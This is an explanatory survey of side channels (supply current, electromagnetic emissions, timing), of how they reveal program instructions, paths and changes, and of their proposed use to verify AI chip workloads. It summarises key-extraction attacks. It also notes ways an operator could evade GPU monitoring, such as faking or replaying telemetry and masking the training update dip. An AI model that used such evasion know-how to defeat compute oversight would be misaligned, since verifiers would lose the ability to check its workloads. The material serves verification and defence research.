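# Inferring what a computer is running from its power draw, electromagnetic emissions and data traffic

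## What can be measured from outside a running computer, and why does it depend on the program?

A side channel is a measurable by-product of computation that carries information about the computation. For example, the supply current fluctuates differently from program to program, and a person with a sensor can record it without a password. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (Sayakkara, Le-Khac and Scanlon, 2019) lists five side channels: memory shared between programs, the time a program takes to respond, the sound of the hardware, the electricity it draws and the electromagnetic radiation it emits. Traffic on memory buses and network links is also a side channel, because an observer who cannot read encrypted data can still measure how much is sent and when.

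Most research on side channels has come from people who wanted to steal secrets or prevent their theft. A newer proposal is to use the same techniques to oversee artificial intelligence. If states or companies agreed to limit the use of AI chips, an outside party (the verifier) would have to check what the party controlling the chips (the operator) runs on them. Few operators would hand over their software, data or model weights, but a sensor clamped to a power cable requires none of these. The same physics determines how much a thief or a verifier can learn from such a sensor.

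In 1985, van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* brought to public attention that a computer terminal's stray emissions can reveal what is on its screen, which he said defence specialists had known for over twenty years. He reconstructed a terminal's picture using an ordinary television set about 50 metres away, and estimated a maximum range of about a kilometre for terminals in plastic cases. In 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that the time a computer spends on an operation with a secret key can reveal the key. In 1999, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun showed in *Differential Power Analysis* that supply current can also reveal keys, and reported that they had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

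### Levels of execution state

Execution state means what a program is doing at a given moment, at any scale from a single addition, which takes about a nanosecond, to a job that can run for weeks. A claim to have "seen what the computer was doing" therefore means little unless the scale is clear.

| Level | What the observer learns | Typical duration | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data value | The bits a circuit is handling | One clock cycle | One bit of an encryption key |
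| Instruction | Which elementary operation the processor executes | One to a few hundred cycles | An addition, a jump, a load from memory |
| Basic block | Which run of instructions, with one entry and one exit, is executing | Nanoseconds to microseconds | The body of a short loop |
| Program phase | Which stage the program has reached | Microseconds to minutes | One round of a cipher; the weight update in AI training |
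| Program | Which software is running, perhaps which version | Milliseconds to months | A particular cipher or language model |
| Kind of job | The general class of the work | Seconds to months | Training a model, answering users' prompts, mining cryptocurrency |

A program's control flow is the order in which its basic blocks execute. An observer can detect patterns in the lower rows of the table without first resolving those in the rows above. For example, training an AI model repeats the same cycle thousands of times, and a slow instrument can pick up that repetition without resolving individual instructions. But if an instrument takes ten readings a second, a 1 GHz processor goes through 100 million clock cycles between readings, and later analysis cannot recover them.

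### Why power depends on the program

Nearly all processors and memory chips use CMOS logic, in which transistors connect each internal wire either to the supply voltage, for a 1, or to ground, for a 0. Every change from 0 to 1 puts charge on a wire, and every change back drains it away. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard law for the power of such a chip:

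P = αCV²f + P_stat

Here C is the total capacitance of the logic, the amount of charge its wires and transistor gates hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in ticks per second. The activity factor α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the capacitance that switches in a tick. P_stat is static power, which the chip draws even when nothing switches.

Static power is the current that leaks through transistors multiplied by the supply voltage. It used to be negligible, but Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025) explain in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* that leakage grew as transistors shrank, until it rivalled switching power in many devices. For an observer, static power is a shifting baseline beneath the more informative part of the signal. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle NVIDIA A100, a graphics processing unit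 (GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most large AI models), at 62.9 watts when it was cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work.

The program affects power draw mostly through α. Suppose a register, a small store inside the processor, holds the byte 10110010 and the next instruction replaces it with 11011001. Five of the eight bits flip, so five wires charge or discharge. If the two bytes were identical, none would. Engineers call the number of differing bits the Hamming distance and use it to predict how much current a step will draw. The Hamming weight, which is the number of 1s (four in the first byte), serves the same purpose when the wires return to zero between values. Both measures are approximations, and Sanjaya and colleagues also describe a refined model in which rising and falling bits draw different amounts of current.

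Instructions change α because they use different circuits. A multiplication switches a large array of adders, while a load from memory activates caches and perhaps the memory chips outside the processor. Kocher and colleagues showed this on a smart card with a clock of about 3.57 MHz. They compared recordings of two seven-cycle stretches, one in which the processor took a jump and one in which it did not, and the recordings differed clearly at the sixth cycle. They attributed the visible differences between cycles mainly to the different instructions. Data values had a smaller effect. A single bit shifted the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the normal scatter at that point, so they had to average thousands of recordings to detect it.

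Data effects can also be large. Kimpson and colleagues repeatedly ran the same matrix multiplication on the A100 with different numbers in the matrices, from all zeros to patterns chosen for the amount of switching they cause. The choice of numbers changed the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.9. Changing the number format from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers changed it by a factor of about 13.5.

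Voltage enters the equation squared because a higher voltage puts more charge on each wire and increases the energy per unit of charge. Raising the supply from 0.9 to 1.1 volts therefore multiplies the energy of every switching event by (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. This is an estimate from physics, which Kimpson and colleagues could not test because they could not fix the clock on their computing cluster. Modern chips adjust voltage and clock together, usually automatically, to suit the load and the available power. A faster clock raises the power without raising the energy of each event, so when voltage and clock both rise, power increases by more than a factor of 1.5.

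A single power reading is ambiguous because the equation has several unknowns. A reading of 400 watts could come from a few switches that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little, at different possible voltages. The pattern of readings over time can tell an observer more, since loops, pauses and changes of phase create a rhythm that is less likely to arise by coincidence.

### How the program's rhythm gets into the air

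A changing current radiates electromagnetic waves, even in circuits not designed as antennas, and the currents in digital circuits often change abruptly. The mains cable can also act as an antenna. Van Eck pointed out that the energy in digital pulses falls off at higher frequencies, while the circuits become better radiators. These two effects can roughly cancel, so emissions may stay level up to several hundred megahertz. He distinguished narrow spectral lines at multiples of the clock frequency from the broadband emissions that irregular data signals produce.

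Much of the strongest leakage is indirect. An AM radio station transmits a steady wave, the carrier, and modulates it by making it stronger and weaker in time with the sound. Computers emit carriers unintentionally, and Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, searched for the ones that programs modulate. The most important came from voltage regulators, the circuits that convert the supply to the low voltage a chip needs by switching current on and off, usually 200,000 to 500,000 times a second. A regulator's emission gets stronger when the processor is busy and draws more current, and weaker when the processor waits. Processor cores, memory controller and memory chips often have separate regulators at separate frequencies, so an antenna can measure each component's activity, while a meter on the common supply would measure only their combined power draw.

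To test for such a carrier, they run a small program that alternates between two activities, such as loading data from main memory and loading it from the cache nearest the processor, at a chosen rate f_alt. If the activity modulates a carrier at frequency f_c, two extra peaks appear, at f_c − f_alt and f_c + f_alt. Because the program switches abruptly between activities, weaker peaks also appear at three and five times that distance from the carrier. In one example, the program alternated 43,300 times a second, and the peaks appeared 43.3 kHz on either side of a carrier just above 1.02 MHz. The researchers then raised the rate in steps of 0.5 kHz. Peaks caused by the program move by the same amount, while those from a nearby radio station don't move, so the method worked without shielding in a city with hundreds of stations.

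An ordinary program does not alternate at a single rate, because its loops take slightly different times on each pass. The side peaks therefore spread into humps that reproduce the mix of periods in the program. Manufacturers also deliberately spread many clock signals over a band of frequencies to meet limits on radio interference, which blurs the humps further.

Besides regulators, Callan and colleagues found carriers from the memory chips' clock and from memory refresh, the periodic rewriting that keeps stored bits from fading. Both varied with how heavily the program used memory. The processor clock did not vary measurably with processor activity on the machines they tested, a result that would be hard to predict from the equation above. An observer therefore has to measure a machine to find out which parts leak and at what frequencies.

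A program can disturb a carrier's frequency and phase as well as its strength. Prvulovic, Zajić and colleagues (2017), in *A Method for Finding Frequency-modulated and Amplitude-modulated Electromagnetic Emanations in Computer Systems*, extended the search to carriers whose frequency shifts with activity. *PhaseSCA* (2025) demonstrated leakage through the phase of the wave, the timing of its peaks, and recovered an encryption key from it with a cheap radio receiver.

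### Instruments and what they resolve

The oldest way to record a chip's current is to put a small resistor, called a shunt, in its supply line and divide the voltage across it by its resistance. Kocher and colleagues suggested about 50 ohms, and by 1999 a well-equipped laboratory could sample the voltage more than a billion times a second with an error below 1 per cent. A shunt close to the chip can resolve single clock cycles on a slow processor, but someone has to cut into the circuit to fit it. A 50-ohm shunt suits only a device that draws very little current, because on a 12-volt line it would pass at most 0.24 amperes. A large GPU needs tens of amperes, so its shunt must have a resistance thousands of times lower.

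A coil clamped around a GPU's power cable can detect changes in current without anyone cutting the cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a Rogowski coil, a flexible ring of wire in which the cable's changing magnetic field induces a voltage. Their coil enclosed the positive conductors of the auxiliary power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and responded to frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz. It registers only changes in current, because a steady current induces no voltage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of probe and notes that, without a separate voltage reading, it measures current and not power.

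A near-field probe is a small loop that picks up the magnetic field a short distance from a component. By moving one across a circuit board, Callan and colleagues traced each of their carriers to the part that produced it. An antenna can be used from further away, but it picks up emissions from the whole machine and everything else nearby. Sayakkara and colleagues used a cheap software-defined radio, a receiver that leaves most of the signal processing to a computer. They held an antenna near an Arduino, a hobbyist's circuit board with a 16 MHz clock, and tuned the radio to 32 MHz, twice the clock frequency. Two programs that blinked a light in different patterns produced visibly different recordings, and loading the new program onto the board produced a third.

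At the other end of the range, a meter on a wall socket or on the feed of a whole building is easy to fit and hard for the operator to bypass, but it measures the combined power draw of every chip behind it, along with fans, cooling and power conversion losses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the reading from such a meter as one dominant job, either training or inference, plus a background of smaller training jobs. The meter can't distinguish individual instructions, but it may still show the slow, regular rise and fall in power from a large job that runs many chips in step.

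Finally, most chips report readings such as power, temperature and utilisation through software. These readings are called telemetry. On NVIDIA GPUs they update at most tens of times a second, and Kimpson and colleagues cite an interval of about 100 milliseconds for power. Their accuracy is uncertain. The only documented tolerance Kimpson and colleagues could find, 5 per cent either way, applies to the power readings of much older NVIDIA chips, and they used it because they had nothing better. But telemetry covers more than power, since one request also returns clock speed and data transfer. Gargiulo and Kulp identify a more serious weakness for oversight, which is that the readings pass through software that the operator controls. An operator could invent them, or replay a recording of permitted work while running something else.

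### Sampling, spectrum and smoothing

A trace is a recording of one signal over time. Digital equipment stores it as a series of samples, so one millisecond recorded at 5 million samples a second contains 5,000 samples. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded five-second traces at a nominal 10 million samples a second, which gives about 50 million samples per trace.

The sampling rate sets the highest frequency a recording can capture. The equipment must take at least two samples per cycle, a requirement known as the Nyquist rule, so Kimpson's rate of about 200,000 samples a second set a ceiling of 100 kHz. Higher frequencies can still appear in the recording as false lower ones, an effect called aliasing. A regulator switching at 250 kHz, for example, would show up as a ripple at 50 kHz. Engineers normally prevent this by filtering out high frequencies before sampling. Kimpson had no such filter, and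 estimated that aliased current added at most 0.32 per cent to the variance of the recorded signal during training but could be up to 13 times as large as the genuine signal on an idle GPU. Idle readings from that set-up may therefore consist mostly of aliased noise, which can still be recognisable if it stays the same from day to day.

For repetitive programs, the spectrum, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency, is often more useful than the trace. A loop that takes one millisecond per iteration produces a peak at 1,000 Hz, and usually more at multiples of that frequency, wherever in the recording the loop starts. A spectrogram, which is a series of spectra from successive short stretches of the recording, shows when each repeating pattern begins and ends.

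Capacitors between the chip and the wall socket store charge close to the transistors, and regulators refill them. If the chip needs extra current for a few nanoseconds, the nearest capacitors supply it, so the cable upstream carries a smoother, slower version of the demand. Callan and colleagues therefore advise placing a power probe as close as possible to the processor. The regulator's radio emission offers a similar view of the chip's load without a probe inside the case. Gargiulo and Kulp first sampled the signal on the H200's cable at 100 MHz and found little above 1 MHz. The part that came from AI work was mostly below about 20 kHz. One cycle at 20 kHz lasts 50 microseconds, enough for tens of thousands of clock ticks, so a coil on the cable can register a program's phases but cannot separate its instructions.

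Slow changes cause the opposite problem. A training job may repeat only once or twice a second, and a coil that picks up nothing below 34 Hz can't measure that repetition directly. But the fast ripple in the current grows and shrinks as the program moves between phases, and its strength can still be tracked even though the steady level is lost. Kimpson averaged the ripple's strength over successive two-millisecond frames of about 400 samples each. An AM radio recovers sound from a carrier in a similar way.

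### Who is observing, and what they know beforehand

Some side channels require running a program on the same machine as the target. For example, two customers of a cloud company may share a processor but no files, and one can still detect which parts of the common cache the other has used. Such a program can often read power counters too. Sanjaya and colleagues give the example of Intel's RAPL, an interface that provides software with energy figures for the processor. This kind of observer needs no equipment, but must get code onto the machine and depends on what the system's owner permits.

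Readings from the external sensors (the shunt, the coil, the antenna and the building's meter) do not pass through the monitored computer's software. This is the sensors' main attraction for a verifier who distrusts the operator, although they and their cables then need protection against tampering.

An eavesdropper on a network link can observe only messages and their timing. Kocher explained in 1996 that timing depends on the program because programs skip steps that an input makes unnecessary, data already in the cache arrives sooner, and some instructions take longer with some operands. A common method of encryption works through the secret key bit by bit and performs an additional multiplication only where the bit is 1. Kocher timed a million such multiplications on a 120 MHz Pentium. They averaged 1,168 microseconds and typically varied by 12 microseconds, depending on the numbers multiplied.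 An attacker who knows the messages can calculate which of them should be slow if a given key bit is 1, and compare that prediction with the measured times.

What an observer can infer also depends on what they have recorded in advance. Profiling means running known programs first, on the same machine or a similar one, and keeping their traces for comparison. Without profiling, the observer must rely on a general model, such as the Hamming distance, or on statistics within the traces themselves. Differential power analysis is unprofiled. The attacker guesses a few bits of the key, uses the guess to predict one bit inside the computation, sorts the traces into two piles by the predicted value and subtracts the average of one pile from that of the other. The difference shows spikes if the guess is right and tends towards zero if it is wrong, because a wrong guess sorts the traces more or less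 at random.

That trick depends on knowing the algorithm exactly. Someone who wants to know which of many possible jobs a GPU is running usually has to profile, and Kimpson describes two ways to do this. A verifier can collect labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips and use them to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort traces. Or it can record only the permitted work, on the operator's chips, and treat anything that departs from those signatures as suspicious. A classifier may fail on a disguise that was not among its examples, while the signature method will treat permitted work that nobody recorded as suspicious.

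### What a GPU does when it trains or runs a model

Large AI models consist of layers of adjustable numbers called weights, and most of their computation is multiplying large matrices. Training adjusts the weights by repeating a cycle called a training step. In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of examples through the layers and compares the output with the desired one. In the backward pass, it works through the layers in reverse and calculates how each weight contributed to the error. The optimizer update then changes the weights accordingly. Some training programs run several forward and backward passes before each update, usually to save memory, which leaves longer gaps between updates.

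Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only forward passes. In a language model it has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the GPU can process all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each token it has to read the weights from memory again but does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so it spends much of decode waiting for memory.

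In the power equation, these phases differ in α and in which circuits switch. Gargiulo and Kulp identify the optimizer update as the most distinctive part of training. They expect memory bandwidth to limit it, since the GPU has to fetch and rewrite a very large quantity of numbers while doing little computation on each. In their recordings, the update appeared as a short, deep dip in power after the intense work of the two passes. Inference has no such update, though decode also relies heavily on memory. An operator who wanted to hide training could try to shorten the dip or surround it with real inference.

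## Can the instructions and the path of a program be recovered?

A disassembler turns a program's machine code back into a readable list of instructions. A side-channel disassembler is designed to produce the same list from a trace, for an observer who can measure the chip but does not have the code. An observer who has the code can attempt the easier task of working out the program's control flow. Researchers have done both on small processors, often with high accuracy in the laboratory.

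### From a trace to a list of instructions

Cristiani, Lecomte and Hiscock (2019), in *A Bit-Level Approach to Side Channel Based Disassembling*, describe the usual procedure. The observer starts by profiling a copy of the target chip on which they can run any code. They record each type of instruction many times, varying the numbers it works on and the instructions around it, because these also change the current. They then cut the recordings into one window per instruction. This is easy on a small chip, where instructions take a fixed number of clock cycles. Cristiani and colleagues used a PIC16F15376, a microcontroller (a processor and its memory on one chip) running at 20 MHz. Apart from jumps, every instruction took four cycles, or 200 nanoseconds, which their oscilloscope recorded as 2,000 samples.

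Most of those samples carry little information about the instruction, so the next step reduces each window to a few numbers, called features. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of samples that vary most between windows. Linear discriminant analysis finds the combinations that best separate the known classes. The choice matters because much of the variation comes from data and noise rather than the instruction. *The B-Side of Side Channel Leakage* (Msgna, Markantonakis and Mayes, 2013) compares both methods on recordings of five pieces of code running on a smart card. The five groups overlapped after principal component analysis and were better separated after linear discriminant analysis.

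The observer then trains a classifier on the features. A common one, the template attack, describes each instruction type c by the average of its features and by their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Assuming a normal distribution, these give P(x | c), the probability of seeing features x if the instruction is c. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the instruction given the features:

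P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x)

P(c) is how common the instruction is. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so the classifier picks the instruction with the largest P(x | c) · P(c).

The last step uses the order in which instructions usually appear. For example, a comparison often comes just before a jump that depends on its result, so an unclear reading after a comparison is more likely to come from a jump than from a multiplication.

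Cristiani and colleagues credit Eisenbarth, Paar and Weghenkel with building the first real side-channel disassembler in 2010. It identified instructions from the power draw of a PIC16F687 microcontroller. *Impedance Leakage Vulnerability and its Utilization in Reverse-engineering Embedded Software* (Awal and Rahman, 2023) gives its accuracy as 70.1 per cent over 35 test instructions, where random guessing would score about 3 per cent. Taking into account which instructions tend to follow others added only a few percentage points. Accuracy fell to 40 per cent on real programs, perhaps because they contain combinations of instructions and data that the profiling code did not cover.

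Msgna, Markantonakis and Mayes (2014) reported far better results in *Precise Instruction-Level Side Channel Profiling of Embedded Processors*. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new trace the label of the recorded traces most similar to it. It recognised without error all 35 instructions they tested on an ATmega163, an 8-bit microcontroller. However, according to Cristiani and colleagues, Msgna's team did not evaluate the classifier on real programs, and another team could not reproduce the result.

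Strobel, Bache and colleagues (2015), in *SCANDALee*, measured electromagnetic emissions instead of power. They combined traces from several probe positions over a PIC microcontroller and recognised 95 per cent of instructions in test code and 90 per cent in real programs. The result for real programs is probably the most informative of the early ones, since those are what an observer would face. But if errors are independent, a disassembler with 90 per cent accuracy will get a run of 20 instructions entirely right only about once in eight attempts. Using a single probe position seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. Arguello, Searle and colleagues (2022) used one position on an Arduino Uno board and recognised 12 instructions with 88.69 per cent accuracy.

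*Power-Based Side-Channel Instruction-Level Disassembler*, by Park and colleagues (2018), reported 99.03 per cent accuracy in recognising instructions on the Uno's processor, the ATmega328P, from power alone. The team chose features by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They also sorted instructions in stages, based on which hardware each one activates, so that no single classifier had to separate the whole instruction set.

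A classifier that recognises only the operation, such as an addition, leaves out the registers and constants it works on. Cristiani and colleagues tried to recover these too. Instructions on their PIC are 14 bits long, and they trained a separate classifier for each bit to decide whether it had risen, fallen or stayed the same since the previous instruction. They used only the part of the trace in which the processor fetches the instruction from memory. At 20 MHz the chip's power trace was flat, but a probe less than half a millimetre above the package still picked up differences between bits. The average accuracy was 99.41 per cent per bit. *Multimodal Instruction Disassembly with Covariate Shift Adaptation and Real-time Implementation* (2024) reports that the accuracy for complete instructions was 95 per cent. If errors in different bits had been independent, it would have been about 92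 per cent, so the wrong bits must have tended to fall in the same instructions.

Awal and Rahman measured impedance, a circuit's opposition to alternating current, which changes as transistors switch. They connected an analyser to a supply pin and identified 11 instructions on the ATmega328P with 96.1 per cent accuracy, and 12 instructions on a simple processor of their own design with 92.6 per cent. But for each signal they averaged 100 readings at each of 10,001 frequencies, about a million readings in all. A single instruction on these chips lasts well under a microsecond, so each signal must span many executions. It would be much harder to follow a program that executes an instruction once and moves on.

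### Finding the path with a hidden Markov model

An observer who has the code can rule out most sequences of instructions before looking at the trace. Software tools can extract the program's control-flow graph, a diagram with a node for each basic block and an arrow wherever one block can follow another. Chilenski, Cybenko and colleagues built this graph for the compression program gzip by recording which instructions it executed on 100 small files (*Control Flow Graph Modifications for Improved RF-Based Processor Tracking Performance*, 2018). They found 936 basic blocks joined by 1,134 arrows, so most blocks had only one successor.

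A hidden Markov model combines the graph with the trace. Its hidden states are the basic blocks, which the observer cannot see directly. Each pair of states has a transition probability, which is zero where the graph has no arrow. The observations are successive segments of the trace. Each state also has emission probabilities, learned by profiling, which describe how likely the block is to produce each observation. The model assumes that the next block depends only on the current one, although in a real program it can also depend on values stored long before.

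The Viterbi algorithm finds the likeliest path. Msgna and colleagues write its main step as

V_t(j) = e_j(O_t) · max_i [τ_ij · V_(t−1)(i)]

V_t(j) is the joint probability of the most likely path ending in block j at segment t and the observations up to that segment. e_j(O_t) is the probability that block j produces observation O_t, and τ_ij is the probability of moving from block i to block j.

Suppose a program has two blocks. Block A reads a sensor, and block B adds the reading to a total. The program starts in A. After A, it moves to B with probability 0.8 and repeats A with probability 0.2. After B, it returns to A with probability 0.9 and repeats B with probability 0.1. The observer can tell only whether the current is low or high. Block A produces low current with probability 0.7, and block B with probability 0.4. The observer records three segments, all low.

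| Segment | Best path ending in A | Best path ending in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 (low) | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098, from A | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224, from A |
| 3 (low) | 0.224 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.141, from B | 0.098 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.031, from A |

At the third segment, the program could have reached A from B (0.224 × 0.9 = 0.202) or from A (0.098 × 0.2 = 0.020). The algorithm keeps the larger number and multiplies it by 0.7. The highest value in the last row is 0.141, for A, and tracing the choices backwards gives the path A, B, A. An observer who classified each segment separately would have chosen A, A, A, because low current is more typical of A. That path has a probability of 0.014, a tenth that of the best path.

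The algorithm keeps only the best path into each block, so the calculation grows in proportion to the length of the recording, even though the number of possible paths in this example doubles with every segment.

### Tracking real programs

Msgna and colleagues tested the method on a smart card with an ATmega163 running at 4 MHz. Their program had five basic blocks and six possible paths. They recorded each block 1,000 times to build the model, then ran the program 1,000 times with varying inputs. In every run, the recovered path matched the one the card reported. The test was favourable because the program was tiny and the transition probabilities came from running it on the same range of inputs.

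Liu, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *On Code Execution Tracking via Power Side-Channel*, studied programs closer to ordinary software. They tracked the execution of nine benchmark programs by measuring the power draw of an STC89C52, a microcontroller with the widely used 8051 design, running at about 11 MHz. They counted 152 types of instruction on the chip, treating an instruction that lasts several machine cycles as several instructions and leaving out those that use external memory.

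An observer often does not know a program's inputs, and so cannot know how often it takes each branch. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced each transition probability with a 1 if the graph allows the transition and a 0 if it does not. This works only if the graph rules out enough transitions. In the two-block example above, each block can be followed by itself or the other, so the graph would rule out nothing and the algorithm would output A, A, A.

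Basic blocks also differ in length, but the standard algorithm assumes that every state lasts one step. Liu and colleagues changed it to look back by the length of the candidate block and multiply together the emission probabilities of all the instructions inside. Using blocks rather than individual instructions as states cut the memory requirement by about 96 per cent, because their version of the AES cipher has 1,472 instructions but only 55 basic blocks. To reduce noise, they also filtered the traces to keep the frequencies that depended most on the type of instruction and least on its data.

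A classifier that looked at one instruction at a time identified its type about 70 per cent of the time. Adding the program's control-flow graph raised the accuracy to 99.94 per cent. The method also identified exactly which instruction in the code was running 98.56 per cent of the time, a harder task because the same type can occur in many places. Most of the improvement came from knowing the program, so an observer without the code would not get it. If the chip ran different code, the algorithm would still return the most likely path through the expected program, though an unusually poor fit can be a sign of tampering.

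Han, Etigowni and colleagues (2017), in *Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!*, tracked programs on a faster and less predictable machine. Their system, Zeus, monitored an Allen Bradley industrial controller with a 120 MHz ARM Cortex-M3 processor. Such a controller is a small computer that runs machinery by repeating a short program. Their antenna, a microphone with its sound capsule removed, needed no electrical connection to the controller but sat only a millimetre from one of its chips.

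On this controller, the same instruction could take longer in one run than in another, so the researchers could not cut the trace into one window per instruction. Instead, they calculated spectra over overlapping windows of 200 microseconds, each spanning 24,000 clock cycles. A neural network then used the sequence of spectra to pick the path that the program had followed. Its accuracy on ten programs ranged from 94 to 100 per cent and averaged 98.9 per cent.

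A hidden Markov model given the same spectra achieved only 40 to 71 per cent. This is weak evidence against the method of Liu and colleagues, because Han and colleagues estimated the model's transitions from the recordings and did not use basic blocks as its states. Zeus also solved a different problem. It chose among complete paths that the researchers had listed in advance and recorded 100 times each, rather than reconstructing a path block by block. They argue that this is often feasible for industrial controllers, whose programs have few branches. It would quickly become impractical for programs with more branches, since 20 independent yes-or-no branches produce more than a million paths.

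### Why some paths look alike

Suppose block 1 can lead to block 2 or block 3, and both lead to block 4. If blocks 2 and 3 produce the same emissions, the paths 1-2-4 and 1-3-4 will look identical. An algorithm can then only guess the more common path, and a longer recording will not help.

Chilenski and colleagues analyse this problem by colouring the blocks of the program's graph, giving the same colour to blocks that the sensor cannot tell apart. How well an observer can track the program depends on how the colours are arranged. They call a graph observable if, after a fixed initial period, the colours seen so far determine the current block. In a unifilar graph, the current block and the next colour determine the next block, so an observer who knows where the program started can follow it from there. A trackable graph gives a weaker guarantee. Several paths may fit the colours, but their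 number grows only polynomially with the length of the recording, not exponentially.

A programmer can improve a graph by adding what Chilenski and colleagues call indicator blocks. These are short loops that have a distinctive colour but don't change the program's results. In the example above, an indicator block between 1 and 3 would separate the two paths. The program would use slightly more memory and take slightly longer to run.

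The researchers tested the idea on an Arduino Uno, with a probe 10 millimetres above the board in a chamber shielded from radio interference. Their program moved at random among 5-millisecond blocks. Without indicator blocks, a classifier misidentified 10.8 per cent of the blocks, and the Viterbi algorithm did not improve the result. With indicator blocks, the algorithm recovered the whole path without error. This approach requires whoever controls the software to cooperate, and so far it has worked on a program the researchers designed for the purpose.

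### Why larger processors are harder

Liu and colleagues state that their method works only if every instruction takes a constant time. Caches break that condition because the same load can take a few cycles or hundreds, so the same code can produce traces of different lengths. Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic compared the emissions of 11 instructions on three laptops. The Register (2015) reported that the laptops had caches of different sizes, which mattered because some of the tests involved cache operations. The researchers aimed to measure how much signal is available to an attacker, not to recover an unknown program.

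Larger processors also work on many instructions at once. With out-of-order execution, a processor starts later instructions while earlier ones wait for data, so no stretch of the trace belongs to a single instruction. If several cores share a power supply, a probe on that supply measures the sum of their currents. Cristiani and colleagues expect that other activity in a complex core would mask the instruction of interest, and that profiling would need enormous amounts of data to average it out. They think classifiers of whole operations are unlikely to work on such chips. They are more hopeful about recovering individual bits, since every processor has to fetch its instructions from memory, but they demonstrated bit recovery only on the PIC.

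Another obstacle is how briefly basic blocks run. Chilenski and colleagues found that half the basic blocks in gzip and md5sum, another common program, had about three instructions or fewer. After they merged blocks that always run one after the other, the median was still only seven instructions. Seven instructions take about 0.4 microseconds on an Arduino Uno, whereas the blocks in their successful experiment lasted more than 12,000 times as long. On a 3 GHz core that completes four instructions per cycle, seven instructions would take about 0.6 nanoseconds. The oscilloscope that recorded 2,000 samples per instruction on the PIC would record about six samples in that time.

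Published results have moved only slightly beyond 8-bit chips. A December 2025 survey by Sanjaya and colleagues describes recent disassemblers for 8-bit AVR microcontrollers and for the ARM Cortex-M0, a 32-bit processor for low-power devices. The fastest targets appear in *A Deep-Learning Approach to Side-Channel Based CPU Disassembly at Design Time*, from 2022, which reports success rates of up to 96 per cent on two commercial chips that use RISC-V, an open processor design, and run at 100 MHz or more. None of these results is for a desktop processor, a server processor or a GPU.

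Observers of larger machines therefore have to track units coarser than basic blocks. Chilenski and colleagues propose merging the blocks of a control-flow graph until each unit lasts long enough for the sensor to resolve. A loop that runs for a millisecond may then count as one unit, whatever instructions it contains.

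## Can an outside sensor notice that a program has changed its behaviour?

An observer needs only a yes-or-no answer to notice that a program has changed, whereas recovering the program's path means picking one sequence out of an enormous number. The change may also repeat, since a loop with one extra instruction takes longer on every pass. Thakur, Moreno and Fischmeister (2020) apply similar reasoning to cars in *CANOA*. Any control unit on a car's internal network can send messages in another unit's name, so they measured each unit's power draw to identify the real sender. They argue that such a method can be more accurate than existing power-based monitoring because it needs much less information than a complete record of execution.

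An attacker can alter a program in many ways, so the observer usually can't know in advance what a change will look like. One-class detection avoids this problem by profiling only normal behaviour and flagging whatever differs from it.

Vedros, Makrakis and colleagues (2023) use a simple version in *Towards Scalable EM-Based Anomaly Detection for Embedded Devices Through Synthetic Fingerprinting*. They give each new trace a strangeness score, the sum of its distances from the ten most similar normal traces, and compare it with the normal traces' own scores. Suppose the observer has 1,000 normal traces, and only five are at least as strange as the new one. A detector that flags anything in the strangest 1 per cent will flag it. This threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, but only if future normal behaviour resembles the recordings.

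A flag shows only that something differs and doesn't reveal what the program is doing. The cause could be an attack, a software update or a failing component.

### How EDDIE detects a changed loop

In 2015, the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security to protect digital devices by analysing their unintended emissions. *EDDIE* (Nazari, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) presented a detector based on the peaks that program loops produce in the electromagnetic spectrum.

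Suppose a processor with a 16 MHz clock runs a loop that takes 32 clock cycles. The loop repeats 500,000 times a second and produces peaks 500 kHz above and below the clock frequency. If an attacker adds a one-cycle instruction, the loop takes 33 cycles and the peaks move to about 485 kHz from the clock frequency. A one-millisecond recording can separate frequencies about 1 kHz apart, so this shift is easy to see if the loop repeats at a steady rate. The method works only if program activity modulates the clock signal, and Callan and colleagues did not find such modulation on the machines they tested.

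*REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) describes how EDDIE works. During training, EDDIE's developers add a small amount of code to the program to show which part of the signal comes from which loop. They then choose the peaks that identify each loop and analyse the source code to find which loops can follow which. During monitoring, EDDIE compares the observed peaks with those of every loop that could be running at that point, and raises an alarm if none fits.

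Because loop times vary a little, the detector has to compare two sets of peak frequencies, those from training and those it has just observed. Slides on the paper by Jin and Yang identify the method as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_observed(x) − F_training(x)|

F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If the training set is large and the observations are independent, D will exceed about 1.36/√n by chance in only 5 per cent of cases, where n is the number of new observations. This threshold is roughly 0.4 for ten observations and 0.14 for a hundred. More observations let the detector pick up smaller changes but delay the alarm.

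Nazari and colleagues tested EDDIE on a real internet-connected device and in a cycle-by-cycle processor simulator. They report that it detected with high accuracy bursts of injected activity lasting only a few milliseconds, and even a few instructions added to an existing loop.

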